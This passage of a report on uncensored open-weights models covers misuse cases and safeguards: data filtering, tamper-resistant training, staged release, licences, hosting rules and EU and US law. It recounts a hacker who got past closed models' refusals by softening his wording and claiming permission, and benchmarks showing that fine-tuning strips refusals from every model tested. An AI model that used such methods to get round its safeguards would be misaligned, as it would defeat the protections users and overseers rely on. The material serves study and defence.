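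In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the hacker toned down his wording, stressed that he had permission, and got what he wanted. Anthropic's September tests, in which safeguarded Claude models resisted every attempt, may reflect later improvements. Still, the closed models available to this hacker almost never refused, so an uncensored model would have given him more privacy but little extra help.

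Uren thinks the same man could now manage with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer, which is plausible but untested. He also points out that criminal hacking and authorised testing look the same unless you know who is asking and why, which limits what any model's refusals can achieve.

Cases that name an open-weights model are rarer, and the best-known ones do not involve uncensored models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malware that got its commands from an ordinary Qwen coding model. The malware used the model through Hugging Face's online service rather than a downloaded copy. The next month, the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware that used gpt-oss. The ransomware turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

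The public evidence on uncensored models consists mostly of people's claims about themselves, such as one that NPR found in a pro-ISIS chat room, and of the sale of criminal chatbots and tools. The studies that counted applications built on uncensored models disagree widely about how many are malicious.

Criminals are interested in open-weights models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that soon after GLM-5.2's release, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily simple jailbreaks worked on it. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint, who had seen the discussions, said many of the AI-written exploits and malware found in real use were not very good. He thinks most attackers still lack the skill to use AI on the scale they would like.

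GLM-5.3 was an early test of the gloomiest forecasts. On 6 October, more than a month after its weights became public, Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

His observation counts against the prediction of an immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence that the model did no harm. Investigators can take months to publish, and no company has a log of how a model on a private server is used. Closed models are therefore likely to be over-represented among known cases. This secrecy may be much of what open models add for attackers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's AI security lead, argues that open models let attackers look for unknown flaws "in the shadows" and run long frauds against many victims with little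 human effort. This is a forecast, and Saxe has since co-founded a security company.

Capability tests and incident reports both show that a person no longer needs expert skill or the newest model to carry out routine hacking, and that models mostly speed up known kinds of attack. Neither shows how many attacks would have failed or never started without an uncensored model. To measure this, a capability test would have to give similar people the altered model, the original, or other tools, and compare how far they got. Investigators would have to know which model an attacker used and what that attacker would have done without it. Both are also largely about computer security, and AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about other fields.

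### Benefits to defenders

Security teams use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's skills can help defenders, and report that selected defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software under Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that some were about 40 years old. Both totals come from the companies that built the models, and finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and the users install the fix.

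Finding flaws helps defenders more than writing exploits does, so Anthropic lets its closed model Claude Fable 5 look for flaws that other tools could find anyway, but blocks the automatic creation of exploits. Professional testers also write exploits, to show that a weakness is real, but Anthropic blocks most of that work too until it can better confirm who its customers are.

In security work, open-weights models are most useful to honest users who lack access to the best closed models. A small company or a volunteer who maintains free software may have no tool comparable to GLM-5.3, while a team that already has access to Mythos Preview gains little from it. The security firm Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weights model it would recommend for security work to people who want results close to those of the best closed models.

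Removing refusals helps defenders more when the original model refuses legitimate security tests. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks, so an uncensored copy would help defenders as little as attackers with such work. Z.ai told the journalists Baptista and Chen that it had designed GLM-5.3's safeguards to allow bug fixing, security teaching and authorised testing, and it delayed the release of the weights to work on those safeguards.

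Saxe told ChinaTalk that AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because they have used it to fix flaws in bulk. He also expects governments to turn open-weights models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful weapons through further training. Attackers could gain the advantage if they learn to exploit flaws faster than organisations can repair them. Large software companies can often release a fix within days, but hospitals, factories and small firms may run unrepaired systems for years, much longer than the four to seven months that AISI measured.

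## Safeguards and rules for weights that anyone can change

Before releasing a model, a developer can decide what it learns, how hard it is to retrain, and when and on what terms to publish the weights. After release, hosting sites and governments have most of the remaining options. Each measure affects only some of the people involved.

### Declining and not knowing

A model trained to refuse a question usually still contains the information needed to answer it. Suppose its pretraining data includes papers on how certain viruses spread. Refusal training teaches the model to refuse questions on the subject, but anyone who trains it to stop refusing can recover the facts. If the developer had removed the papers before pretraining, the uncensored model would still answer, but incorrectly.

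In the marginal-risk formula given earlier, refusal training lowers $c$, the share of harmful requests that the model carries out. Filtering the training data lowers $q$, the chance that the model's help works. An uncensored model has a high $c$ by design, so only a low $q$ limits what people can do with it.

Some developers instead try to remove knowledge after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning takes less compute than pretraining a new model, but it tends to suppress the knowledge rather than delete it, and a little further training often brings it back.

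### What filtering achieved in biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with and without text related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for terms from a long list, such as "pathogen", and flagged those that contained too many. Fewer than 10% were flagged. In the strictest version, the team removed every flagged document. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the last stage of pretraining and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

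The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons research but harmless in itself. It did not test whether the models could help to make a weapon. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version, in which the model never saw the choices side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on common sense, reading and subjects other than biology did not drop.

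The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

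The ten thousand steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could cheaply run thousands more. They think the main obstacle is finding good training text. Building the WMDP questions and the accompanying documents cost more than $200,000. Truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, which would deter a hobbyist but not a government laboratory.

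Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions, each answerable from the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked once the researchers also fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if an agent does the searching for a novice. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that nobody seems to have tested whether a large model that lacks knowledge of a field is as bad at searching it as a person who lacks that knowledge.

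The method probably works better against some dangers than others. Precise scientific facts appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can remove most of their sources. But a model can learn rudeness or a willingness to obey without any particular source, and models pretrained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. Teaching models false biology did not work. Models with altered papers mixed into their training data often scored higher on the dangerous questions than filtered models without them.

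These were small models with no chat training, and the team stopped pretraining them once the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. Results on stronger models are less encouraging. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective when OpenAI's researchers applied it to gpt-oss. Still, unlike a licence or hosting rule, filtering affects everyone who downloads the model, including people who would ignore any rule. It doesn't hinder people who already have the removed text or who switch to an unfiltered model.

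### Moonshot's filtered Kimi

Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than biology knowledge, because programmers need much of it to write and repair software. Refusals had not worked well for Moonshot's Kimi K3. TechInformed reports that government testers found its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to reduce the model's hacking ability itself before publishing the weights.

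Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had seen hacking ability rise steadily as it trained the model further. The company traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping ordinary programming tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with both left in. Each model received a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and passed if it made the program run code of the model's choosing within three attempts. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

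| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The new training raised Kimi K3's score by 57 points, and the cuts reversed about a sixth of that gain. The released model fails twice as often as the uncut version, but it still solves four tasks in five.

Moonshot aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. By its own figures, the cuts moved the model from above DeepSeek's open model to slightly below it. The company also argues that open access helps people who check old code for flaws, and that its model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A developer could meet this standard and still release a very capable hacking model, as long as a rival had released a better one first.

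The comparison is useful because few companies publish results with and without a safeguard, though Moonshot designed and ran the test itself. It does not test the method in *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot made its cuts in the later stages of training, after the base model had already learned from unfiltered text. The 81% also applies only to the model as released. Someone who trained it further on their own security data might recover some of the lost 9.5 points.

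### Training a model to resist retraining

A developer can also try to make a safeguard harder to remove. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this by practising against simulated attackers. They first gave a model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then repeated a cycle hundreds of times:

1. A program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
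2. It measures how much dangerous knowledge the copy has recovered.
3. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would recover less.
4. It also penalises changes in how the original handles harmless text.

The quantity to minimise has one part for resistance and one for ordinary ability:

$$L(\theta) = \lambda_1\, \mathbb{E}_a\big[L_{\text{resist}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

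Here $a(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack $a$, and $\mathbb{E}_a$ is the average over attacks. $L_{\text{resist}}$ is low if the attacked copy still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and $L_{\text{keep}}$ is low if the original still behaves normally on harmless text. The developer uses $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to choose how much ability to give up for resistance.

For $L_{\text{resist}}$, the team rewarded the model for making the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next token of dangerous text, and this defense held through the whole simulated attack. They had first tried the more obvious approach of rewarding the model for making the attacker's training loss high, but the model learned to hinder only the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack recovered.

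They tested the method on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack. Most of these attacks were several times longer than the simulated ones. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Dangerous subject, unprotected | Protected | Protected, after attacks | Other subjects, unprotected → protected |
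|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

The protected models' scores stayed close to chance, while most attacks defeated every earlier method in the comparison. But the protection lowered scores in other subjects by an average of 10.6 points, a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. After attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with the protected model and 72.5% with the ordinary one. The protected model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

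Inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of training examples or more, but the best hold for only several hundred steps when other researchers later attack them, according to Casper and colleagues. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weights models, including five with published defences. They could make every model comply with harmful requests while it kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. The model protected by Tamirisa's method did somewhat better than its undefended counterpart in the worst case, but even before any attack it scored about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended one.

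Casper helped to write the review, *TamperBench* and *Deep Ignorance*, so they are not three independent assessments. *TamperBench* tested only defences meant to preserve refusals, so its poor results do not apply to filtering.

Such defences may be more useful when fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards by accident. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmful compliance after harmless fine-tuning averaged 0.35 for an undefended Llama and 0.26 for one with a defence called CRL. CRL made almost no difference against deliberate attacks. It could help a hospital or a school that fine-tunes a model on its own documents, but it would not stop the maker of an uncensored model.

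### Delayed and staged release

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and offered to scan open-source projects for flaws.

The delay gave some defenders a head start, but it did not make the weights harder to alter, and uncensored copies appeared within days of the release. Z.ai had acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model once the weights were public. Many organisations also take far longer than two weeks to install fixes. A delay helps the developer and its chosen partners, but it protects everyone else only while it lasts.

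Withholding weights also hinders defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the breach by OpenAI's agents, guardrails on American models blocked its requests for help, so the company used GLM-5.2, according to Axios.

A developer can also release a model in stages. Casper and colleagues describe test periods with a small group of users, in which the developer watches for unexpected uses and can still change the safeguards or cancel the wider release. The developer can also publish part of the model and keep the remaining layers on its own servers. This keeps some control, but the model runs slowly because the user's computer has to exchange data with the server for every token. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and researchers do not yet know how much harder it would be to reconstruct a large one.

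Developers can best use the time before release to test what others could do by modifying the model. OpenAI did this when it retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weights model whose developer reported such a test before release. Without one, a developer that publishes weights is relying on the behaviour of the original version, which users are free to change.

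### Licences

Meta's licences for Llama require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain separate permission. They also bind every user to a list of prohibited uses, including weapons development and malware. For Llama 3.2 and Llama 4, the list also prohibits intentionally removing the model's safety measures, so making an uncensored derivative of either version breaks the licence even if nobody misuses it.

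Chinese developers have also added conditions. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a licence that *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes as restrictive.

A licence gives the developer grounds to sue people who break its terms or to demand that they stop. This matters to a company with products, lawyers and a reputation, but very little to someone who uploads altered models anonymously. Despite its licence, Llama has remained one of the two model families that people most often uncensor, and the first LLaMA licence did not prevent the 2023 leak. Licences can also deter legitimate research, since a university that wants to study an uncensored Llama has more reason to worry about the terms than a fraudster does.

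To enforce a licence, a developer must first know which model someone is using. Casper and colleagues describe methods for working out from the weights alone whether one model was derived from another, and watermarks that a developer can build into the weights. The methods that examine weights need access to the suspect model's files, so they suit public uploads better than models available only through a website. Developers can sometimes detect watermarks in a model's answers, but they still struggle to make watermarks both hard to notice and hard to remove.

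### Hosting sites

People who modify a model need somewhere to publish it, so Hugging Face can act against them even when the original developer could never identify them. NPR, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, says hosts can limit access to models specifically trained for "harmful purposes".

Those words plainly cover a model fine-tuned to write fraudulent emails, but hosts have to decide whether they also cover a general assistant without refusals, whose maker may say it is for novelists or security testers. A rule against every uncensored model would be simpler to apply, but hosts would also have to remove the research models and Perplexity's version of R1.

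Hugging Face has applied its policy unevenly, and thousands of the altered models described earlier remain listed, partly for practical reasons. Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites struggle to find the models that break their rules because there are so many models, their designs differ, and new ones arrive constantly. Testing every upload would be expensive, and searching for words such as "uncensored" would lead uploaders to leave those words out. The methods for tracing a model's descent could help, because a host has the files and could check them for copies of a model it had already removed.

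Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face adds a commercial interest to these decisions. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so it would gain from having a library that developers trust and that carries as many models as possible, but these aims may conflict.

Stricter hosting rules would mostly affect casual users, who download whatever they find first. People who have saved copies or use other sites would still have access to the models. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool for removing refusals available even if hosts take altered models down.

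### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the European market. Since August 2025 providers have had to document new models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations, the provider must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act exempts open-source models from some of the documentation, unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission does not consider a licence open source if it limits the number of users, as Llama's does.

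The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when a person who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result. As a general rule, this happens if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original training:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines substitute a third of $10^{25}$ calculations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ for other models. The new provider of a model without systemic risk has to document only the changes.

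Hardly any of the derivatives in circulation come close to using a third of the computing that went into pretraining their base model. For Alpaca, that would be roughly 27,000 chip-hours, more than a thousand times what the Stanford team used. Removing a model's refusals often takes less work than Alpaca did, and merging or quantizing a model requires almost no training. The rule is a sensible basis for assigning paperwork because it measures how much of a model somebody has made, but it does not measure how much more dangerous the model has become.

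For uncensored models, the Act therefore applies mainly to the developer of the original model. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, signatories whose models pose systemic risk are asked to make safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. Based on the evidence in *TamperBench*, no developer of an open-weights model can promise that refusals will withstand such attacks, so developers would probably have to rely on filtering, or not publish their most dangerous models. Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025.

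People who build products have separate duties. For example, a company that sells a companion app based on an uncensored model is the provider of that app and has to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Someone who runs the same model privately at home has no such duties.

### American proposals

In late April 2026, NCITE, the counter-terrorism research centre, demonstrated uncensored models to members of the US House. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that he was frightened by how readily available such material was on "kind of the black market". NPR pointed out that people find the models and the tools on Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

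The later bills in Congress, described earlier, are about Chinese models and government purchasing. The Senate's draft defence bill also covers derivatives, so the Defense Department's ban would apply to an uncensored Qwen but not an uncensored Llama, because Qwen came from Alibaba. The bill would not restrict private modifiers, hosts or users.

California came closest to making developers responsible for what others do with their weights. The bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused catastrophic harm. Responsibility would have passed to someone who modified a model only if their fine-tuning was very large-scale and cost more than $10 million. Anthropic spent about $4,400 removing GLM-5.3's refusals, so under such a rule the original developer would have had to plan for that change. Supporters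 of open weights objected that no developer can foresee every change to a public file. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law does not stop them from releasing weights, and it places no duty on hobbyists who alter a model or on sites that host the result.

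American law mainly punishes users for the harm they do with a model. Fraud and hacking are crimes whichever model a person used. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 also makes it a crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. These laws apply without having to define an uncensored model, but the police still have to find the offender and usually act only after someone has been hurt.
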